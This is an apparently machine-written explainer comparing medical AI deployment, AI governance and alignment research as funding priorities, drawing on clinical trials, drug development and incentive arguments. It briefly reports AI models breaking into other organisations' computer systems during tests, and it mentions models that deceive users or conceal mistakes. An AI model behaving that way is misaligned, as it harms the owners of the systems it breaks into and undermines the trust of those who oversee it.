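# Medical deployment, governance or alignment research: how to choose priorities for beneficial AI

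## The three priorities and how each is meant to do good

Setting priorities for beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding which of three competing kinds of work should get money, staff, computing power and political effort first. Medical deployment uses AI to care for patients and to discover and test treatments. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

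Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give away. It could pay for a trial of an AI diagnostic tool in rural clinics, a group of lawyers and engineers who advise governments on AI, or a laboratory that studies why AI models sometimes deceive their users. An AI company with spare engineers and computing time faces much the same choice, as does a government with a limited budget and little legislative time. The choice is perhaps hardest for a graduate, because it is difficult to divide a career among all three.

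By late 2026, the choice among these priorities affects how a great deal of money will be spent. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) estimated that the charitable commitments of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and of the SpaceX founder Elon Musk could reach almost $300 billion, and reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI's foundation had published detailed plans for its share. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The companies with money to spend on curing diseases therefore also make the products that worry people in governance and alignment.

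### Three theories of change

Each priority rests on a theory of change, which is a stated chain of steps from an activity to the good it should produce, with the assumptions that each step needs. The term is used by planners of social programmes. *TOC Background*, an introduction from the Center for Theory of Change, recommends starting from what a group wants to achieve, not from what it already does. *How Does Theory of Change Work?* explains that planners work backwards from the long-term goal, identifying the changes that would have to come just before it, and continue until they reach something they can do now. They write down their assumptions along the way so that somebody can test them.

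Whether a company starts from a technology or a goal makes a practical difference. A company with a good language model will tend to start from the model and look for a use. If it started from the goal of reducing deaths from tuberculosis, it might find that the model would help, or that the problem is a shortage of nurses.

For medical deployment the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers gather data about patients, molecules or diseases.
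2. They train an AI model that proposes drugs, reads scans or advises health workers.
3. Trials in people show that the drug or the tool works and is safe.
4. Regulators approve it, and hospitals and clinics pay for it and use it.
5. Patients live longer or in better health than they otherwise would have.

For new drugs, this chain most often breaks at clinical trials. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, an announcement of grants from the OpenAI Foundation, cite a 90% failure rate for drug candidates in trials. If that rate holds, most of the extra candidates an AI system produces will also fail, unless they are better than current ones. To address this earlier in the chain, one of the grants goes to OpenADMET, which will create open datasets and competitions to test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, so that fewer bad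 candidates reach a trial. Mahajan and Trefethen write that AI systems can make verifiable discoveries in parts of mathematics without new data, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need more observations of the world as well as more capable models.

A tool that advises a nurse has fewer steps to go through than a drug before it reaches patients, but clinics still have to adopt it and it has to work in practice. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) concluded from the history of broadband, cloud computing, mobile devices and social media that deployment took longer than technologists had predicted, although the effects spread wider. They see promise in AI aides for nurses and physician assistants in places with too few doctors. They also want randomised controlled trials before wide use in any field where mistakes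 can hurt people, and monitoring afterwards, which adds to the delay.

Governance has a less tidy chain, because nobody knows in advance which decision will turn out to matter. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, proposed a model in which research does good by way of later decisions. Filled out a little, it looks like this:

1. Researchers and advisers study how AI could cause harm and which rules or agreements might prevent it.
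2. Their work builds up what Dafoe calls assets: technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, and competent experts with credibility and connections.
3. At some point a head of state, a chief executive, a general or a diplomat faces an important decision and draws on those assets.
4. The law, standard or treaty that results changes what developers and users of AI do, and prevents harm.

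The weak point is the decision itself. Dafoe predicts that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, citing the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, bluffs, bargains over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few men. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and according to Dafoe, Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly.

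Dafoe concludes that governance research does good mainly through people who are ready when they are needed. He attributes perhaps 80% of its value to things other than the written findings, such as trained researchers, networks and authority. This is his own estimate, and it favours a field he had spent years building. Funders would also find this value hard to compare with that of medical deployment, where trials can count deaths, because nobody has a good way to measure authority.

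The end goal of AI governance is also somewhat vague. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* urges people in the field to state explicitly what outcome they are working towards. One candidate is a world in which defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones. Someone who wants that will support different laws from someone who wants, say, a halt to the most advanced systems.

The chain for alignment research starts in the laboratory:

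1. Researchers find a way in which AI systems depart from what people intend, for instance by concealing their mistakes.
2. They develop a method that corrects the behaviour, or at least detects it.
3. The method goes on working in models more capable than the ones they studied.
4. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, adopt the method even where it costs them time or performance.
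5. Powerful AI systems do what people intend, and people remain in control of them.

Alignment research is most likely to fall short because methods developed on current models may not work on more capable ones. Researchers can experiment only on existing models, but the failures they most want to prevent would occur mainly in future ones. Even if a method works, developers may not use it. Dafoe points out that those who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety.

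That last worry ties alignment to governance. Dafoe treats the two as sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. If governments and companies calm the race, developers have more time and the technical work becomes less urgent. If researchers invent reliable ways to verify what an AI developer is doing, countries can sign agreements that they would not otherwise trust. Governance can also address harms that alignment research has no obvious way to fix. Besides misuse (someone uses AI unethically) and accidents (a system causes harm that its developers could have foreseen or prevented), Dafoe describes structural risks, where the harm comes from competition and incentives and no single person is at fault. He compares AI to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl and climate change although nobody chose them.

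### Direct and indirect benefits

An AI system can do exactly what its user intends and still do no good to anyone else. Cullen O'Keefe made this point in a series of blog posts written while he worked at OpenAI. *AI Benefits Post 4*, part of that series, lists the questions he thought anyone trying to provide AI benefits had to answer. By "AI benefits" he means good that people would not ordinarily get from profit-seeking firms. A firm has little reason to supply a benefit it cannot charge for, such as slower climate change. It also has little reason to supply a product whose users are too poor to pay much, even if the product would greatly improve their lives.

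O'Keefe separates benefits in this sense from alignment. He borrows a list from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, of things an AI system might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences or interests, or moral values. Only alignment with moral values would guarantee that a system is beneficial, because the others concern what one person wants or needs, and that person may not care about anyone else. A system can also be useful without being well aligned, though O'Keefe grants that alignment might help.

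O'Keefe also distinguishes his subject from "AI for Good", the label for the many projects that apply a particular technique in a particular field, such as language processing in schools. These projects usually do some good. He wants to know first how a company should choose among them, and he thinks the answer should not change much each time the technology improves.

A benefactor's help might not involve AI at all. A benefactor can do good directly by applying AI to a problem, or indirectly by earning as much as possible, perhaps within some ethical limits, and giving the money to whoever can use it best. These options compete, because an engineer who spends a year on a charitable application could have spent it on a profitable product. The better choice depends on the organisation. A company that trades shares by algorithm probably has little software that would help the very poor, but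 it can easily donate money. A start-up that translates a language spoken mainly by poor people will never have much profit to donate, but it can do enormous good by offering its service cheaply. O'Keefe doesn't think the option of giving money excuses companies from taking on risky AI projects, because many of the most beneficial applications probably haven't been invented yet.

Anthropic's direct work includes two of the three priorities. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research, applied biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits in-house because they have commercial as well as public value. Anthropic's new fund, financed with company shares, might make large donations to charities or direct payments to groups of people. Governance fits less easily into this division between in-house work and the fund, because a company that pays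 for advice on how governments should regulate it has an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

### Terms for comparing priorities

A chain can be sound at every step and still be a poor use of the next million dollars. The usual terms for comparing uses of money come from charity research. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, explains most of them in detail.

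*Scale* is how much better the world would be without a problem. Cancer accounts for about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7%, so cancer is the bigger problem on this measure.

*Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how far extra work would reduce a problem. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of ill health, but many scientists believe its causes are very hard to treat, which counts against working on it now.

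*Neglectedness* is how little people spend on a problem. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming, which makes factory farming more than a thousand times as neglected.

*Marginal value* is the good done by the next unit of money or work, rather than the average good done by every unit so far. Mass immunisation of children is very effective, but governments and large foundations already fund so much of it that a new donor may do more good elsewhere.

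*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If a graduate takes an alignment research job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, her counterfactual impact on the laboratory that hires her is close to zero.

80,000 Hours combines scale, solvability and neglectedness into a single estimate of the good done per extra person or dollar. The result depends heavily on how broadly the problem is defined. A carefully chosen narrow problem will usually score higher than a broad one. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Medical deployment is a very broad category, so comparing all of it with one promising line of alignment research largely decides the result in advance. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected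 problems* recommends judging neglectedness by the solution instead. Medicine as a whole is crowded, but an open dataset that no single laboratory has a reason to pay for may have no other funder.

Counterfactual impact is a particular problem in AI. Anthropic regards its safety and biomedical research as commercially valuable, so it would presumably do a fair amount of both without any charitable motive, and a donor who funds the same work may add little. Talent also matters for the graduate. 80,000 Hours reports that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which could easily outweigh a moderate difference between fields.

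### Where people disagree

People who agree on all of these terms still rank the three priorities differently, partly for moral reasons. They may disagree about whether a year of healthy life for a patient today should count for more than a small reduction in existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours measures scale mainly by the effect on future generations. It tells readers with other values to substitute their own definition, and doing so can be enough to reverse a ranking.

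The choice also depends on what a person expects advanced AI to be like. Dafoe describes three views: a few systems vastly more intelligent than people, a large and varied population of AI systems, or a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. The more likely a person thinks the first is, especially if such systems might arrive soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on safety work at the companies most likely to build them. Someone who expects something more like electricity will want to spread effort across many institutions and kinds of expertise.

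A benefactor also has to decide how much proof to demand. O'Keefe contrasts well-studied options such as cash transfers with speculative ones such as an untried application of AI. He compares the choice to a gambler deciding how long to try different slot machines with unknown odds before settling on one. He also leaves open whether a benefactor should give now or invest and give more later. Having more to give in twenty years is of little use to someone who fears that dangerous systems will arrive within a few years.

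The remaining disputes are more practical. One is how much another hundred million dollars would add to a field that may be short of experienced people rather than money. Another is whether legislatures, regulators and rival governments would allow the plan that looks best in theory.

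## The case for medical deployment first

Putting medical deployment first could help people who are ill now with treatable conditions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. These patients received care, but it was not good enough. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Language models now do very well in medical exams and cost a few cents per patient to run, so it seems a waste not to use them.

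Supporters also value medical deployment because researchers can measure its effects on health. They can give a tool to half the clinicians in a clinic, count how many patients recover, and find out within months whether the money did any good. They can't run a similar trial on a treaty or on a catastrophe that has never happened.

The most ambitious part of the argument is that AI could speed up medical research itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". If he is right, new treatments will matter far more than better use of existing ones. Some people conclude that more people will die for every year advanced AI is delayed.

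### From a model to a healthier patient

Several things have to go right before an AI model improves a patient's health. The model has to be able to produce the right answer. Developers have to build it into a tool that works in a busy clinic or on a phone. A clinician or patient has to use the tool, give it the right information and respond appropriately to its advice. Even then, the tool may not improve the patient's health, because many illnesses clear up without treatment and some get worse even with it.

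Much of the enthusiasm for medical AI comes from the first of these steps, where models score well on tests. An experiment led by the University of Oxford shows how much can go wrong afterwards. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, reports that researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios each. They randomly assigned each person either to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use its usual methods, such as a search engine. In one of the scenarios, which doctors had written, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance.

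When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. The control group, which had no AI, did just as well as the people using the models.

Most of the knowledge therefore got lost in the conversation. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), users often did not know which details the model needed. Small changes in a question's wording produced very different answers, and when a model mixed good advice with bad, people struggled to tell them apart. Newer models may be better at asking follow-up questions, but exam scores cannot confirm that because exams do not test conversation. Because the participants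 were not ill, the experiment could measure the quality of their decisions but not what would have happened to real patients.

A clinician should find it easier to give a model the right details. The best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the patient's record while the clinical officer fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer may ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

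*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The trial covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

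Getting clinicians to use the tool took a lot of work. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In the first month of the new version, clinicians who saw red warnings corrected only slightly more of the problems than colleagues who could not see them. Penda then appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually, and told them how they ranked against their peers. Its engineers also had to cut the response time to under three seconds. Korom and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what clinics get out of them the "model-implementation gap", and they consider it a bigger obstacle than the quality of the models.

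In 2019 and 2020, before it used a language model, Penda added simple decision trees to its electronic records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, and with the help of other quality work, the share of care that followed the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. The decision trees covered only a narrow range of conditions, so Penda wanted something more flexible. But most clinics in poor countries have no such reminders. For them, the counterfactual impact of a language model is how much more it would improve care than a decision tree bought with the same money.

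Agweyu and colleagues, with several of the same Penda staff, ran a separate trial from April to July 2025 to test whether fewer errors meant healthier patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

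In the raw numbers, treatment failure was slightly less common without AI. But the clinics differed a good deal in how many patients they contributed to each group, and once the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the result favoured AI. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have cut the odds of treatment failure by almost half or raised them by 8%. That range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

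The clinicians' work clearly improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The odds for an appropriate treatment plan rose by nearly as much. Yet the researchers found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they handled high blood pressure. This may be partly because clinicians often did not take the tool's advice. The experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

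Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. His colleague Alastair Denniston pointed out that many patients in primary care have conditions that go away by themselves, so better clinical reasoning makes little difference to them. Penda's care is also already unusually good. The tool might help more in a worse clinic, but nobody has tested that.

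A small effect could still be worth paying for. The model cost $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. The trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is correct, the model cost $8 per failure prevented, excluding software, training and coaching. But the true number may be zero. Deaths and hospital stays are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in them. Supporters of medical deployment are right that its benefits can be measured, but for cheap tools with small effects, measuring them can cost far more than the tool.

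AI has done better in breast cancer screening, where the task is narrow and nobody has to describe symptoms to a chatbot. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms so that some went to one radiologist and some to two. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that in the trial's earlier results, reading work fell by 44% and the number of cancers found rose by 29%.

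Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

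The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was at most 20% worse than the usual method, and the upper end of that confidence interval falls just inside the limit. AI may reduce interval cancers, but the trial did not show this. Screening with AI caught a larger share of the cancers present (80.5% against 73.8%) and gave no more false alarms. Unlike reading time, interval cancers matter to patients, but they are still only an indirect measure of deaths. The trial's strongest evidence is that radiologists can do much less reading without missing more cancers.

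### Which health projects look most promising

A 44% cut in reading work can save a hospital in Stockholm money. In a country with a handful of radiologists, the same cut could let them screen women who would otherwise get no screening, which is worth much more. The research group Rethink Priorities came to a similar conclusion when it reviewed the field in October and November 2025 for Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

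The reviewers listed 258 organisations that use AI in health care and built rough cost-effectiveness models for a selection of them. They left out organisations that mainly do research and development, so the review does not cover new drugs. In their models, most of the value of diagnostic and decision tools came from treating more patients, and greater accuracy mattered less. Suppose a clinic can take chest X-rays of 100 people a day but its radiologist can read only 20. Software that is no more accurate than the radiologist could let the clinic find five times as many cases of tuberculosis.

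The reviewers judged six uses of AI as follows:

| Use of AI | How it would help | Need for donations | Potential value for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Health officials spot outbreaks earlier | High | High |
| Diagnosis | More people get tested, with better accuracy | Low to medium | High |
| Support for clinical decisions | Health workers treat and refer patients better | Medium to high | Medium to high |
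| Checking medicines | Inspectors catch fake or weak drugs | Medium | Moderate |
| Efficiency of services | Clinicians save time on paperwork | Medium | Low to medium |
| Patient behaviour | Patients keep to their treatment | Low | Low |

The estimates for individual organisations differed by more than a factor of 1,000. If the best one bought a year of healthy life for $50, the worst would need more than $50,000 to do the same. A donor who chooses medicine but picks a project carelessly could easily lose more than by choosing the wrong one of the three priorities.

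Some of that spread must come from error, though. Rough guesses vary widely even when the true values are close together, and the project that ranks first was probably helped by assumptions that happened to favour it. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the assumptions can alter the results. It also found that the organisations with the most advanced AI usually had the weakest evidence, while the better-studied ones relied on older methods. Because the AI usually came with new equipment, training and ways of working, Rethink Priorities did not try to estimate how much of the benefit came from the AI.

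Organisations in poorer countries looked most promising, since people there are sicker and have less access to care. But only about a third of the organisations using frontier models worked in such countries. The reviewers rated clinical decision support fairly highly, while noting that there was little evidence of its effect on patients. They wrote before Agweyu and colleagues published their trial. The Penda result is a reason to lower that rating somewhat, at least for clinics that already work well.

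### From a target to an approved drug

To develop a new drug, researchers first pick a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They design a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals, then in three phases of trials in people. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug, and someone must agree to pay for it.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a useful test of AI because AI helped with both the target and the molecule. The disease scars the lungs, and no existing treatment can reverse it. Insilico's software picked out the enzyme TNIK as a target, and other software then generated molecules that might block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from discovering the target to naming a candidate for further testing in roughly 18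 months. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico puts its average time from starting a project to naming a candidate at 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years across the industry. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution because nobody outside the industry has checked such figures.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues) describes the drug's first trial in patients, a phase 2a trial, which is an early test of safety that also looks for signs of an effect. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dose schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. Rates of side effects were similar across the groups, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

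The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the highest-dose group (confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). These averages are encouraging because doctors regard a change of about 80 ml as large enough to matter to a patient.

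These results are also very uncertain. The gap between the two groups is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the margin of error at about 130 ml either way, so chance could account for all of it. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, according to AJMC, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing. Forced vital capacity is also an indirect measure of how long patients live and how easily they breathe, which are what they care about. Finding out whether rentosertib works will require a longer trial with several hundred patients.

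The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda acquired for $4 billion. Takeda tested it against a placebo and an older pill, apremilast, in two phase 3 trials. Doctors score psoriasis by how much skin it covers and how severe it is. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, scores had improved by at least 90% in 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib in the two trials, compared with about 16% on apremilast and 5% or less on the placebo. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a rival from Bristol Myers Squibb that works in the same way.

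These are strong results from large trials, and the trials measured something patients can see for themselves. It is less clear how much AI contributed. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation of molecules, which chemists used before the recent wave of AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". By its count, US regulators had not fully approved any such drug as of October 2026. Their decision on zasocitinib is due in early 2027.

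Zasocitinib's benefit also depends on what patients would take without it. The US regulator has already approved Icotyde, a pill from Johnson & Johnson, which brought up to 55% of patients to the same level of improvement in its own trials. Alumis has a third pill with similar results. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but zasocitinib's advantage over these alternatives looks modest. Takeda expects to earn $3 billion to $6 billion a year from zasocitinib at its peak, so it had enough commercial reason to develop the drug without a donor's encouragement.

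Most candidates never get that far. The same tracker gives success rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): about 70% of drugs go on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2, and 25% to 30% from phase 3. Together, these rates imply that only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, a slightly higher failure rate than the 90% that Mahajan and Trefethen cite.

AI could raise the number of new drugs by supplying more candidates or better ones. If companies put twice as many drugs of the same quality into trials, they would get twice as many successes but also pay for twice as many trials. If better candidates raised the success rate in phase 2 from 33% to 50%, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce about 50% more successes. Better candidates would therefore deliver much more for the money, but no one has yet shown that AI can supply them. Too few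 AI-designed drugs have gone through trials to calculate a reliable success rate, and some of the early ones failed.

### When experiments and trials set the pace

Amodei's prediction depends on AI doing far more than choosing molecules. It would design experiments, direct laboratory robots, tell human scientists what to try next, and invent new methods of measurement. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

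He accepts that intelligence alone cannot do everything. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from more ideas. Amodei therefore asks about the "returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task would go if the people or machines doing it were cleverer. In biology he sees several limits:

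- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Good data are scarce. Biologists have huge quantities of measurements, but few that isolate one cause from thousands of others.
- Living things are complicated, so even a very clever scientist cannot always predict what a change will do.
- Trials in people are slow, partly because of rules and paperwork.

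Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. He guesses that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that together these account for more than half of all progress. His main example is CRISPR. Biologists knew about it in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several such discoveries. Amodei takes this pattern and the CRISPR delay as signs that talent is scarce, and estimates that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

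This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. CRISPR looks overdue because we now know it was important. Biologists in the 1980s had thousands of other curiosities to investigate, most of which led nowhere, and even a brilliant scientist might have needed experiments to tell which ones mattered. Scientists who have made one great discovery also get more money and better students, which makes a second more likely whether or not they are unusually talented.

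Amodei writes that many biologists have long doubted the value of AI in their field because software can analyse data but cannot improve it. He replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that could run the experiments. If Mahajan and Trefethen are right that medicine needs new observations as well as better models, paying for open data now makes sense under almost any forecast of AI progress, because a more capable model would get more out of the same data.

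Clinical trials are a harder problem. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it in people takes six, using AI to make the first part ten times as fast would cut the total only from 10 years to 6.4. Amodei replies that many projects can run at once. Patients would still wait years for the first new drugs, but after that ten times as many could arrive each year. That works only if ten times as many trials can also run at once, and a phase 3 trial needs 300 to 3,000 patients, along with willing doctors and hospitals.

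Trials could be smaller if the drugs were better. Amodei thinks much of their slowness comes from the need to test drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that extend life by a few months. The statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of proof, a simple trial needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is a measure of how much patients vary. If the effect is a fifth as large as the variation between patients, the trial needs about 400 people per group. Triple the effect and it needs about 44. A tenfold increase in weak drugs would swamp the trial system, but a tenfold increase in very effective ones might not. Safety sets a limit here, because a trial of 88 people will usually miss a side effect that harms one person in 1,000.

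The achievements of AI-designed drugs so far fit the ordinary pattern. Zasocitinib seems to be a better pill in a field with several good ones. Rentosertib may slow or partly reverse a terrible disease, or may do nothing. Neither is close to the kind of discovery Amodei's forecast depends on, but his forecast concerns AI systems more capable than those that helped design these drugs.

Amodei suggests several ways to speed up testing, though not in detail. Governments could cut paperwork, or some countries could offer simpler rules for trials. Regulators could move faster when a drug plainly works. He notes that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 got approval in nine months, and argues that two months might have been enough. Scientists could also develop laboratory models or simulations that better predict what will happen in people, so that fewer trials fail.

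His list also includes biomarkers, measurements that stand in for outcomes that take too long to observe. A drug against ageing would need them, or its developers would have to wait decades to see whether people lived longer. Amodei adds that such a measurement must be hard to game. The Penda trial shows how a substitute can mislead. If a regulator had judged AI Consult by the quality of clinicians' notes and treatment plans, the tool would have passed easily, and nobody would have learned that patients' recovery had barely changed. The more a regulator relies on substitutes to save time, the more important it is that somebody later checks them against survival or recovery.

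Reformers often want more testing of chatbots and decision tools than the law now requires. Adam Mahdi, senior author on the Oxford experiment, argues that developers should test them with a wide range of real users before release, much as drug companies test medicines. But AI models change faster than researchers can publish. The Penda trial used the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in June 2026, when much more capable models were available.

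Penda's first study points to a cheaper way of testing. The company had already decided to introduce the tool in stages, so it chose at random which clinicians would get it first and used records it already kept. It gathered almost 40,000 usable visits in eleven weeks. At that rate it could reach 100,000 in under seven months, and a health ministry with more clinics could get there much sooner. Such a trial would need better follow-up, however, because fewer than 40% of patients answered Penda's calls. A donor who wants to advance medical AI might achieve more by paying for that follow-up than for another tool.

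Amodei himself spends most of his effort on the dangers of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explains that market forces will probably bring about many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas what people do now can greatly change the risks. He also worries that an AI company that talks too much about benefits will sound like a propagandist. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers and starts from the same definition of powerful AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found that essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

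This argument is awkward for anyone who wants to put medicine first, because it comes from the man who has made the boldest claims for medical AI. It does not apply equally to all medical work. Takeda will sell psoriasis pills without charity, and hospitals in rich countries will buy software that saves their radiologists time. But nobody stands to make much money from spotting an outbreak early in a poor country, or from finding out whether a four-cent consultation with a language model keeps a child out of hospital.

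## The case for governance first

A company can know how to make an AI system safer and still decide not to, because the work takes time and its rivals keep selling in the meantime. People who put governance first think this is the main obstacle to beneficial AI.

Suppose a company could spend three more months testing a new model. The delay would cost it $200 million in sales, and would cut the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage from 6% to 1%. On average that prevents $500 million of damage, so the world as a whole is better off if the company waits. But most of the damage would fall on strangers. If the company expects to pay for only a fifth of it, waiting saves the company $100 million and costs it $200 million, so it releases the model now. In general, a company that cares only about money will wait if

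s × Δp × D > c

where D is the damage, Δp is the fall in its probability, s is the share of the damage the company expects to pay for, and c is what the delay costs it.

The figures are invented, but they help explain why companies sometimes ask for rules that bind them. Much of c is business lost when customers go to a rival. If the rival has to wait too, most of those customers stay, so c might fall to $50 million and the company would choose to wait.

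Competition can make products safer when buyers bear the risk. Car makers advertise safety because the buyer will be sitting in the car. But when an AI agent breaks into somebody's computer system, the victim is usually not a customer of the company that built the agent, and has no way to reward it for being careful. Competitive pressure also depends on how close the race is, since a company far ahead of its rivals loses little by waiting. Amodei (2026), who runs one of the competing companies, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

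Laws and institutions also affect who benefits from AI. Hospitals, for example, will hesitate to rely on a diagnostic tool until they know who is responsible when it is wrong.

Other harms could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. Dafoe's example is nuclear deterrence. Undersea sensors and AI analysis of satellite images could make it easier to find another country's missiles, and a government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to fire early. He calls such changes risk factors, because they make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Working on them can still be a better use of resources, just as policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than chemotherapy.

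### What governance research produces

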